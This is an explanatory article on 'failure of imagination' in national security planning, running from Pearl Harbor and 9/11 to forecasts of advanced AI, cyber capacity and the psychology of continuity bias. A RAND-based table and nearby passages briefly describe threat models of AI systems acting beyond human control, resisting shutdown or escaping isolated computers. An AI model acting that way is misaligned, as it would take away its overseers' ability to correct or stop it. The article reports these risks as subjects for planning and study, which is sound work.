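# Failure of imagination about advanced AI in national security planning

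## What a failure of imagination is

In national security writing, a failure of imagination is a failure to think of a possible future, or to examine it once someone has thought of it. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and presidential staffs decide years ahead which dangers deserve money, people and plans, and the dangers they overlook get none. American writers have used the idea to explain the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and the al Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001. Some analysts now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that governments plan for a world much like the present one while the technology advances quickly.

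The phrase "failure of imagination" covers several mistakes that call for different remedies. A planner who never thought of an event needs new ideas. One who thought of it but dismissed it needs a reason to reconsider, and one who believed the warning but did not act needs money, authority or courage. The writers who gave the phrase its present meaning did not all have the same mistake in mind.

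### Clarke on nerve and imagination

Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer, sorted bad predictions about technology into two classes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Two Fabius Maximus blog posts, *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) and *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), reprint abridged versions of the chapters. A "failure of nerve" happens when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept where they lead. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a man long distances through the air, although earlier writers had published the basic facts of aeronautics. A "failure of imagination" happens when a forecaster handles the known facts correctly, but vital facts are still undiscovered and he does not admit that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte held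 in 1835 that astronomers could never learn what the stars are made of, which they later did with the spectroscope, an instrument that determines chemical composition from light. Clarke thought nobody could have imagined the spectroscope, so he faulted Comte for claiming that the knowledge would always be out of reach, not for failing to foresee the instrument.

Clarke's main military example is a failure of nerve. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb to a city would be impossible for many years, and added, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking." According to the account that Fabius Maximus reprints, a simple calculation showed that a rocket able to carry the five-ton bomb between continents would weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. The Pentagon virtually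 abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years. Soviet planners faced the same calculation and built the rocket. Clarke advocated space flight and admitted to enjoying "I told you so", and he collected pessimists who turned out wrong without counting those who turned out right. His cases show that experts can make this error, but not how often they do.

Clarke later used the phrase more loosely. In an article from about 1970, he described the chief engineer of the British post office, who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. Clarke called this a failure of imagination too, although the telephone already existed and no vital fact remained undiscovered. The engineer had failed to foresee how people would use the telephone. National security writers mostly use the phrase in a similarly broad way, and many of their examples would be failures of nerve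 under Clarke's 1962 definition.

### Schelling on the unfamiliar and the improbable

In 1962 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. Schelling thought that governments had rarely been more expectant than Washington was before the attack, but that it had expected the wrong thing. Officials concentrated on a few "obvious" Japanese moves and did not hedge against the one Japan made. *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (SKMurphy, 2018) quotes long passages from the foreword.

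He traced the error to a habit of confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable. A contingency that planners have not studied looks strange to them, so they judge it improbable and see no need to study it, and it continues to look strange. No one gathers evidence about the contingency itself. The low estimate reflects what the planners have read and rehearsed, and they would give an equally low estimate for a likely event they had never discussed.

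Schelling also thought the raid was less improbable than it looked. It was a long shot for Japan, but so was any war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war the raid was hardly reckless. The chance of a raid on Hawaii may have been small in peacetime, but the chance of a raid given war was much larger. By late November 1941 officials believed that war was close, so they needed the second estimate. They had also forgotten, Schelling wrote, that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". The fleet that Washington regarded as protection gave Japan a reason to strike. He called the general condition "a poverty of expectations", a preoccupation with a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely.

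Wohlstetter concluded that planners must accept uncertainty and make plans that work despite it. A CIA review of her book found this less fully applicable to its own day, because the government of 1941 had lacked any capability for systematic analysis and unified estimates. Forty years later, there was still dispute over how far improved organisation can guard against surprise.

### The 9/11 Commission on making imagination routine

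The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks, published its report in 2004. The chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* lists four kinds of failure: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. In the executive summary, excerpted in OnTheIssues' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, the commissioners called the failure of imagination the most important, explaining that they did not believe leaders had understood the gravity of the threat.

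The remedy they proposed was bureaucratic. Finding one clever person who can picture an airliner as a weapon would not be enough, they argued; agencies had to make the exercise of imagination routine. Intelligence officers had spent decades after Pearl Harbor developing methods against surprise attack, and the commissioners boiled these down to four steps:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
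2. Identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible.
4. Adopt defences that deflect the attack or at least trigger an earlier warning.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center took none of these steps for attacks using aircraft. The 9/11 Commission believed that if its analysts had considered such an attack from al Qaeda's side, they would soon have noticed that the plotters needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have become an indicator. Analysts watching for it would have seen the significance of a July 2001 FBI report about possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and of the arrest that August of Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. The commissioners concluded that the methods had not failed, because nobody had really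 tried them. Their reasoning is plausible, but it relies on hindsight, a danger they raise at the start of the chapter.

### Three failures under one phrase

A government can be unprepared for an event for three reasons. Non-conception means that nobody thinks of the event. Dismissal means that somebody does, but the people responsible judge it too unlikely to examine. Inaction means that those people accept that it could happen but do nothing. Non-conception and dismissal are failures of imagination. Inaction is not, although it leaves a government equally unprepared.

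Pearl Harbor was mainly a case of dismissal. On 27 November 1941 the Navy Department sent out what it called a war warning, reproduced in OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*. The department expected an aggressive Japanese move within days and listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula, or possibly Borneo as the likely objectives. It did not list Hawaii, although the 9/11 Commission noted that, in retrospect, American intercepts pointed to Japanese interest in it. The CIA writer Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, treated national stereotypes and wishful thinking as central, which also fits dismissal because people who underrate an enemy will not look hard at what he might attempt. There was some inaction as well. The warning ordered a defensive deployment, but a historian quoted by the 9/11 Commission judged that alert measures "bowed to routine".

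The record for 9/11 is fuller, and it shows that people in government had thought of the method. The 9/11 Commission called the possibility "imaginable, and imagined". An Algerian group hijacked an airliner in 1994 and may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a plotter in Philippine custody described talk of flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1999 the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among its scenarios but judged it unlikely. Its analysts reasoned that al Qaeda wanted to free prisoners and that a suicide hijacking would leave it no chance to bargain for them. This argument had some force, but it depended entirely on an assumption about motive, and the CIA wrote no assessment of hijacking scenarios that might have tested it. Planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command considered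 an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hits the Pentagon. They dropped it early because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

The scale of the September 11 attacks comes closer to something officials had not conceived of. Before 2001, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser who had pressed hardest for action, asked his superiors to imagine the day after a strike that killed "hundreds". The attacks killed more than 2,900 people, by the count in the executive summary of the 9/11 Commission's report.

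Inaction is harder to establish. Presidents Clinton and Bush told the commissioners that they had understood bin Ladin to be dangerous, and officials in both administrations regarded an invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable. The commissioners inferred from the pace of policy that the threat "had not yet become compelling". The scheme's categories are hard to tell apart here because an official who believes a warning but does not act looks the same from the outside as one who acknowledges it without believing it, and memoranda seldom show the difference.

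Richard Clarke testified that he thought a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, probably hundreds of thousands. No agency can examine everything its staff can imagine. To fairly accuse an agency of dismissing a possibility, a critic therefore has to show, using only what people knew beforehand, that it deserved scarce attention more than the others did.

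### Forecasts, scenarios and AGI

The FAA paper contains a scenario and a forecast, the two tools that planners use to think about the future. The suicide hijacking was a scenario, a possible future that planners describe to test a plan, without claiming that it is the likely one. The judgment "unlikely" was a forecast, a statement of how probable an event is or when it will happen. Good forecasts include a number and a date, such as "a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030", so that someone can score them later. One outcome proves little about such a forecast, and a forecaster's skill shows only over many of them. "Unlikely", with no period attached, is almost impossible to score. Scenarios are not scored this way, and one that never happens can still be useful if it exposes a weakness in the plan.

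*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) makes a similar distinction between probabilistic and possibilistic thinking. Probabilistic planners list outcomes, estimate the probability and impact of each, and rank the options accordingly. This method fails when they leave an outcome off the list or round a small probability to zero. A 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, which justifies some spending, but rounding the chance to zero makes any spending look unjustified. Possibilistic planners set probability aside and ask what an event would do if it happened. This avoids both problems but gives them no way to decide how much to spend on one imagined disaster rather than another.

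Much of the argument about AI concerns the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work at or above human level. Definitions differ on whether AGI must match an ordinary worker or a leading expert, and on whether it must also do physical work. Two people can therefore give dates decades apart while disagreeing about little except the definition. In his article of about 1970, Clarke expected "ultra-intelligent machines", probably by 2001, and said that all bets would be off once they came. His date, at least, was too early, which is the opposite error to the failures of imagination he catalogued in others.

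### Kinds of technological surprise

AGI is only one way technology could upset a plan. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, defines a strategic technological surprise by three conditions. A technological development has to overturn assumptions that are central to existing plans, and do so by surprise. It also has to change an area of strategic importance, and as a result governments have to respond on a large scale. The paper groups these surprises by the stage in a technology's life at which they occur.

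| Kind | What catches planners out | Example from Langan Riekhof and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A discovery overturns accepted science | Prions (1982) challenged the view that infection requires DNA or RNA, and forced changes in food and blood safety |
| Timing | A technology arrives at an unexpected moment | The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years before American estimates |
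| Novel use | People turn a familiar device to a new purpose | Soldiers in Ukraine used hobby drones to spot for artillery and drop grenades |
| Diffusion | A technology spreads faster or further than expected | Facebook went from a network for college students to a global source of news in about a decade |
| Later effects | Consequences appear long after adoption, or in another field | Asbestos had many industrial uses before researchers found that it causes cancer |
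| Combination | Several technologies together do what none did alone | Personal computers, smartphones and wireless networks turned a link between mainframes into the public internet |

Clarke's failure of imagination, in its strict 1962 sense, belongs under emergence. Langan Riekhof and Lin consider emergence rare and, because researchers now publish so openly, less likely than surprise from new uses. They see greater risk in unplanned applications and slow, systemic disruption. An analyst could therefore correctly forecast the month AGI arrives and still be surprised by how people use it.

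The definition is imprecise. Whether a surprise counts as strategic depends partly on how policymakers respond, which Langan Riekhof and Lin concede is "somewhat discretionary", so a government could in principle keep a shock from counting by ignoring it. Some of the examples also fit loosely, since it is hard to say whose core planning assumptions asbestos invalidated. Surprise also depends on who is surprised. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a failure of imagination among American policymakers, but most AI researchers were not shocked by it.

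There are three competing claims about what national security planners are getting wrong about AI. The first is that they underestimate it because they assume, often without saying so, that the future will closely resemble the present. This is called a continuity assumption. The second is that they overestimate it, and prepare for abilities that the systems lack or for changes that will come much more slowly than enthusiasts expect. The third is that they have received good warnings about AI and have not acted on them.

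## The case that planners underestimate AI because they expect continuity

The people who make this case rarely accuse planners of ignoring AI. They accuse them of expecting too little from it, and they blame a way of reasoning that feels cautious:

1. Analysts judge what AI will be able to do by what it does now.
2. They picture a somewhat better version of that tool in an otherwise unchanged world.
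3. They therefore miss what follows when many copies of a system run at once, work faster than people, become cheap and reach new users.

The parts of this argument come from a forecaster, two former officials and several analysts who have written for RAND, and no single author sets out all of it.

### Judging future AI by present AI

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) compared two ways of forecasting AI. One is to extrapolate from AI's past abilities and how fast they changed. The other is to estimate from first principles how hard a task is, using what the human brain needs to do it, how much training data exists and how easily a system can learn whether it succeeded. Erdil thinks extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI already does passably. Tasks that AI cannot do at all have no trend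 to extrapolate, and he expects most of the future economic gains to come from them, so he thinks a forecaster who only extrapolates will guess far too low.

He cites a series of forecasters who assumed that future AI would resemble the AI of their day. In an influential 2013 economics paper estimating which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Systems that learn from data soon worked without such rules. From 2012 to 2019 the leading systems learned to make predictions from labelled examples, and some economists began to describe AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. Systems that generate text and images came next. Erdil also reprints a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. It has no entry for programming, mathematics, question answering or image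 generation, all prominent AI abilities by 2025.

An economic forecast can assume continuity through its inputs. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would be cost-effective on 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI saves 30 percent of labour costs on those tasks. Labour is half the total cost, so total cost falls by 15 percent and each dollar buys about 17.6 percent more (1/0.85 ≈ 1.176). Multiplying 4.6 percent by 17.6 percent gives a gain of about 0.8 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure. These inputs describe the AI of the early 2020s. If future systems could affect 60 percent of tasks, and automation were cost-effective on 80 percent of those, the same calculation would give about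 8.4 percent. Those higher inputs are invented for illustration, but a forecaster can't use this method to tell whether the real ones are about to change.

For tasks that no AI can yet do, Erdil starts from the brain, which proves that some physical system can do them. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and that a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes about 10^24 operations. AI developers passed the second figure around 2023, so in his view what they still lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and Erdil uses physical limits on evolution to argue that finding such an algorithm needs at most 10^45 operations. He estimates that developers had already used between 10^26 and 10^30.

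He then assumes that each tenfold increase in computation between the present level and the cap is equally likely to succeed. A thousandfold rise by 2030 is three tenfold steps. Fifteen steps separate 10^30 from the cap, so the chance of success is 3 in 15, or 20 percent. He halves this to 10 percent in case the model is wrong, but believes the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

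Nobody can measure the cap, and the assumption of equal chances is a guess. Starting from 10^26 would give 3 in 19, or about 16 percent, before halving. Erdil also chose his historical cases, and he cites Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 as an example of reasoning from first principles, though that date has not arrived. But a planner does not need the 10 percent to be exact. A planner who leaves human-level AI out of a ten-year plan is treating the chance as zero, and would need a reason to believe that.

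### A better tool in an unchanged world

Teddy Collins worked at the AI company DeepMind and then in the Biden White House, where he helped write the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 interview that he co-hosted, he recalled officials in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies who agreed that AI would be a very big deal, but then pointed to one well-defined process that it might speed up by 30 percent in the next 18 months. Collins called this "limited incrementalist thinking" and said he had seen it more often than the opposite mistake of expecting AGI to transform everything as soon as it appears.

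Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, wrote the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security: The Fierce Urgency of Now*. He thinks people respond to any new technology by asking how it can help them do what they already do. When IBM introduced the personal computer, his law firm thought it would be great for word processing. Military officers likewise think of AI as a way to help pilots and intelligence analysts. Danzig thinks these uses are worthwhile but minor compared with the change he expects, which he likens to the move from feudalism to markets. Nobody in 1500 could have foreseen how markets would change family life, cities and the state over the next two centuries. He thinks AI could have equivalent effects in perhaps less than a decade.

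ChinaTalk's introduction calls the habit of expecting continuity "present bias". Danzig sees it in organisations as much as in the individual judgment that psychologists study. He thinks bureaucracies have weights, as AI models do. A model's output depends on numerical weights set in training. The Army concentrates on land warfare, the Navy mainly on the sea and the Air Force on the air. No service concentrates on cyberspace, so budgets and promotions give it too little weight. A separate cyber service was still a proposal in June 2026, when *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (Stassis, 2026) reported that two think tanks had examined a plan to create one.

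The Army has a project that fits Danzig's description. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that a task force at Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, programs that pursue tasks with some independence. Cyber Protection Teams already exist to defend military networks, and the task force has kept the unit but put software into roles such as network analyst. This may be a sensible way to start, since commanders already know what the team does and who answers for it. But a plan built around one familiar team gives nobody a reason to ask what 10,000 such teams could do, or what would happen if a criminal gang had a few hundred.

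Forecasters who take AI very seriously can make a similar mistake by correctly predicting the quantity they are tracking but forgetting that people will react as it changes. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a forecaster who knew how fast infections were doubling could still exaggerate the difference between countries with and without lockdowns, because frightened people stayed at home and avoided restaurants even without orders.

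Forecasts about AI had similar gaps. Some people who expected rapid progress did not foresee that a product like ChatGPT would alarm the public and make regulation easier to propose. Early writers on AI safety spent much effort on whether a very capable system could escape from an isolated computer, but companies connected their systems to the internet because it was profitable. The commercial argument for doing so was in print by 2015, so forecasters could have considered this outcome, although hindsight makes it look more obvious than it was.

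One remedy is to describe the whole world in which a forecast comes true and check that the people in it behave believably. A defence plan would fail this check if it assumed AI could write attack software as well as the best human programmers while rivals' budgets, alliances and defences stayed the same.

### Five problems and the assumptions they would break

RAND began a programme on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, who work on these questions there, published a paper on five problems in February 2025, and Mitre presented the problems to a Senate subcommittee that March in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He defined AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He did not name the planning assumption that each problem would break, but his descriptions imply one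 for each.

| Problem | What AGI might do | Present-day assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Give one side a sudden, decisive weapon, such as a cyber strike that leaves the victim unable to strike back | Military advantages grow slowly, and a victim can always retaliate |
| Systemic shifts | Change what wins wars, for instance by favouring hiding over finding or mass over precision | Today's measures of military strength will still rank countries correctly |
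| Empowered nonexperts | Coach untrained people through the steps of developing dangerous weapons, such as virulent malware | A shortage of expertise keeps such weapons in few hands |
| Artificial entities | Act beyond human control and resist shutdown | Every actor in a crisis is a person or a group of people |
| Instability | Push governments and companies into a race in which one side attacks out of fear | Deterrence depends on weapons that exist |

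The problems differ in how far they depart from what planners already expect. Artificial entities depart the most, because military doctrine is about human opponents. Nonexperts and instability would worsen dangers that governments have long worried about, namely terrorists with advanced weapons and arms races. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he thinks advances in related fields are lowering the practical barriers.

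Systemic shifts could matter more than a wonder weapon. Mitre cites research on military innovation suggesting that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. If so, the country that first builds AGI may gain less than a rival that reorganises its forces around the technology. The pursuit of AGI could also cause instability even if AGI never works, because a government might act on a mistaken belief that its rival is close to a decisive advantage.

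### A million programmers

Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers as capable as the top 1 percent of humans "at the touch of a button". The example involves a skill that people already have, but in much greater supply.

The United States has a large cyber workforce, but nothing on that scale. According to GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the Defense Department has almost 440 organisations for cyberspace operations, with about 61,000 military and civilian personnel and over 9,500 contractors. A million is about 16 times the number of personnel, or 14 times the total including contractors.

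A closer comparison is the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out operations for US Cyber Command. It reached full capacity in 2018 with around 6,200 people in 133 teams, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service*. A million is about 160 times as many people. It is also 500 times the size of the Cyber National Mission Force, which counters foreign hackers and has 2,000 people, according to the military press release *Cyber National Mission Force conducts change of command* (DVIDS, 2026). No country could close the gap by hiring, because even a world with 50 million programmers would have only 500,000 in its top 1 percent.

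Computing power is one of several limits that would shrink the effect. The company would need enough idle chips to run all the copies. If each copy used as much computation as Erdil's estimate for a brain, a million copies would need 10^21 operations a second, roughly the peak output of a million of the leading AI chips of 2023. The real requirement could be far lower, because developers can run several conversations on one chip at once. Still, the company could not serve paying customers with the chips it was using for the government.

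The company would also decide who got access. Danzig complained in 2025 that the government had not integrated the leading AI companies with national security, even though they were American. In a video published with his testimony, Mitre (2025) said that the military needs a place with enough computing power and the right networks for operators to experiment with AI. Without one, commanders might have a million programmers available and no way to use them on a classified operation.

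Programming is also only part of a cyberattack, since attackers have to get into the right system and know what will happen once they do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects. Attackers cannot predict the results with confidence, they struggle with complex classification structures, and they cannot assemble enough experts. He argues that the shortage of experts has mattered most and that AI will mainly relieve that. His account supports Mitre's example, but it also means that adding programmers would leave other constraints in place. A million programmers studying the same software would find many of the same flaws, and defenders would have AI too. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, Galvin (2026) reported for the National Academies, which advise the US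 government on science, that frontier systems are expanding what both sides can do. Danzig calls the advantage of moving first "significant but perishable", since whoever gets the new model first can repair their own software before others attack it.

Human approval would slow things further. Cyber Command's director said it carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, or about 22 a day (Nextgov, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026). If one in a hundred of the new programmers proposed one operation a day, commanders would receive 10,000 requests daily, more than the number of missions the command carried out in all of 2025.

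The delay puts a ceiling on speed. If programmers account for a share *p* of the time an operation takes, and AI makes that part *k* times faster, the whole operation speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose an operation takes 100 days, with 80 for programming and 20 for getting approval, gaining access and predicting the effects. Making the programming 160 times faster cuts the total to about 20 days, so the operation is about five times faster. Many operations could run at the same time, so total output might grow by much more.

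Some of these limits exist only because a careful government imposes them on itself. A criminal group does not need a general's approval to act, and an attacker who wants disorder has little need to predict exact effects. A planner who relies on human approval to slow AI down is also assuming continuity, because the delay depends on everyone with access keeping to the present rules.

### Preparing for the hardest cases

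In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Chorev and Predd argue that national security leaders seldom choose their crises. The September 11 attacks reversed President George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions pulled President Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they had mostly not planned for the most challenging forms those forces could take and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd expect AI to cause greater disruption, possibly this decade. They want leaders to work out now which policy trade-offs they might face and what they can do early, whether or not they expect much from AI.

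This advice does not depend on a forecast. When an interviewer for RAND asked Mitre in 2025 how AI would develop over five years, he answered, "To be honest, I don't know." But he thought AGI was plausible and its consequences large enough to justify preparing. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd warn that assuming otherwise risks leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". Mitre proposes modest preparations. He wants officials to understand the technology, operators to experiment with it, and the government to write contingency plans for events such as a loss of control over an AI system or a sudden Chinese lead.

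Chorev and Predd's historical cases are all dangers that materialised. They leave out dangers that governments prepared for but never faced, so they cannot show how often such planning proves useful. Preparing for one worst case can also aggravate another. In the RAND interview, Mitre considered a crash programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. It might secure an American lead, but it might also provoke China into a race. A moratorium would reduce the danger of a rogue AI but risk letting China pull ahead. The advice to "assume the worst" is therefore unclear until someone decides which worst outcome matters most.

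Danzig would put more effort into the present. He is sceptical of the concept of AGI and expects AI to be "spiky", advancing quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. He worries that officials treat AGI like the coming of the Messiah and use it as a reason to wait. He met a similar preference for waiting in the 1990s, when he pressed the Joint Staff to vaccinate some troops against anthrax and some of its members wanted to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg helped him by calling that idea a fantasy. Danzig wants planners to think in months and years, instead of dealing with today's emergencies and leaving technology to the next decade. He also wants them to hire experts, teach senior officers how AI works and build closer relations with AI companies.

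Collins and Danzig worry about different groups of officials, but both groups assume continuity. Some officials expect a 30 percent improvement in one process and think the rest of the organisation will stay the same, while others are waiting for AGI and think little will change before it comes.

### Whether planners have really made this mistake

Most of this evidence shows that large change is possible, not that it is likely. Mitre declined to forecast when AGI would come, and Erdil's calculation gives a low probability based on assumptions that another forecaster could reasonably reject. The case for preparing for an unlikely event depends on how much damage the event would do, how much preparation would reduce that damage, and what else the money could buy. The million-programmer example helps in estimating the damage but not the other two quantities.

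The evidence that planners have neglected such change is thinner still. It consists largely of what Collins and Danzig remember about colleagues they do not name. Both had good access, but both also wanted the government to do more about AI, and people remember the meetings that frustrated them. Plenty of evidence shows that the ideas were circulating. A Senate subcommittee heard Mitre's testimony. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), technical communities had long anticipated AI's effects in that field. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, argues that AGI will emerge within a decade and that the military profession must explain why its dangers differ from those of nuclear or chemical weapons. These sources show that defence planners could easily have come across the possibility, but not that the people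 who write budgets took it seriously.

A modest forecast also doesn't prove a failure of imagination. The officials Collins met may have been right about what AI would do for that process in 18 months. They may also have considered a much larger transformation and judged it improbable for good reasons. If critics count every cautious estimate as a symptom of present bias, planners can't show that they considered the question and disagreed. A fairer test would examine the planning documents. If planners state their assumption about AI, give reasons for it and name the evidence that would change it, they have examined the alternative, even if they turn out to be wrong. If they never state the assumption, the charge is much stronger.

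Danzig himself says the Defense Department "doesn't need a wake-up call about AI" but has to "get out of bed". On his account, some of what looks like a failure to imagine a different future may be a failure to act on one that officials already accept.

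## Why people and organisations expect the future to resemble the present

Langan Riekhof and Lin call it human nature to assume that the future will resemble the past, and that something which has not happened yet probably won't. They offer no evidence for this claim, and it is too broad to test. Psychologists have found narrower errors that could produce the same assumption, and the way government offices work could also contribute to it. Any of these causes could lead even a planner who has heard plenty about AI to give too little weight to large changes. But the main experiments used students, and none tested security analysts judging AI, so it is uncertain how far each finding applies to them.

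### Missing causes go unnoticed

Engineers draw a fault tree to list everything that could make a system fail. Each branch is a main kind of cause, with particular causes listed under it. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied whether people notice when such a tree is incomplete. Their tree for a car that won't start had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car failed to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

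Some participants saw the full tree, while others saw one from which the researchers had cut three branches. Those with a pruned tree should have put the failures from the missing branches under "all other problems". One pruned tree lacked the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People with the full tree put 39 of the 100 failures on those three branches and about 8 under "other", so people with the pruned tree should have put about 47 under "other". They put only 14 there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. People with a second pruned tree, which lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, should have put 61 under "other" but put only 23 there.

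Fischhoff and colleagues also found this insensitivity in experienced garage mechanics, whose "other" category grew by about half as much as it should have.

Some of the shortfall may have been reasonable. A participant who saw no ignition branch might have counted a bad spark plug as an engine problem. Participants may also have trusted the researchers to leave out only trivial causes. A junior analyst may trust an official list of threats for the same reason, but the error matters more there because the people who wrote the list may have missed something too.

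The result applies only partly to AI. Participants worked alone for a few minutes, while analysts can spend weeks on a question and consult colleagues. But the mechanics could have used their experience of repairing many cars to spot the gaps, and nobody has comparable experience of crises caused by advanced AI. The experiment shows that people neglect whatever is missing from a list, whether it is new or old, so it leads planners to expect continuity only if they build their lists from past events. A planner whose list contained only exotic AI dangers would probably underrate ordinary ones.

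### Vague possibilities seem less likely

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people assigned more failures to a branch when it appeared as two separate branches. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around results of this kind in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself. Each description has some "support", which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If *s* is support, the judged probability of hypothesis A rather than its alternative B is:

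P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Spelling out the ways an event could happen brings more evidence for it to mind, so people usually judge it more likely. This is called the unpacking effect. In one experiment, students estimated the share of American deaths due to natural causes, and their average answer was 58 percent. Other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent. They also gave accidents alone 32 percent, the same share the first group had given to all unnatural causes together.

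In an example with invented numbers, an analyst estimates the chance that AI will cause a national emergency within five years. "An emergency caused by AI" has a support of 2 and "no such emergency" has a support of 8, so she puts the chance at 2/10, or 20 percent. Suppose a colleague instead asks her about an emergency caused by an automated cyberattack, a failure of trading software, a weapon designed with AI, or anything else. If these have supports of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, the total is 4 and her estimate becomes 4/12, or 33 percent, although she has learned nothing new. If she unpacked "no such emergency" instead, by listing ways five years could pass without one, its support might rise from 8 to 12, and her original estimate would fall to 2/14, or 14 percent.

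This could partly explain why planners expect continuity. They can describe next year as a continuation of the present in detail, down to the ships and budget lines, while "AI transforms warfare" may be a single vague phrase to them. The theory does not establish whether 20 or 33 percent is closer to the truth, and a planner can also use detail to make an unlikely event look likely.

The unpacking effect also has exceptions. Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of two opposing hypotheses add up to 100 percent, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below that. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking an event into untypical examples could lower its judged probability. Illustrating "AI causes a crisis" with only the strangest cases might therefore make it seem less likely.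 Expertise gives limited protection against the effect, since doctors have shown it when judging possible diagnoses. Doctors do usually find out whether a diagnosis was right, but an analyst may wait a decade to find out whether a judgment about a new technology was.

### Growth that outpaces intuition

A third error is to underestimate quantities that multiply. In 1975 the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series such as an imaginary pollution index that ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so after five more years the index should pass 20,000. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to participants did not improve their answers.

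Suppose the longest programming job an AI system can finish starts at one hour and doubles every six months. An analyst has seen the first four readings (1, 2, 4 and 8 hours). Because the last increase was four hours, she assumes the length will keep growing by four hours every six months.

| Months from start | Doubling (hours) | Analyst's straight line (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 16 | 12 |
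| 36 | 64 | 20 |
| 48 | 256 | 28 |
| 60 | 1,024 | 36 |

At 24 months her forecast is only a quarter too low, which she might put down to bad luck. At 60 months the true figure is 28 times her forecast. Checking the forecast at 24 months would have given her little warning of how wrong it would later be.

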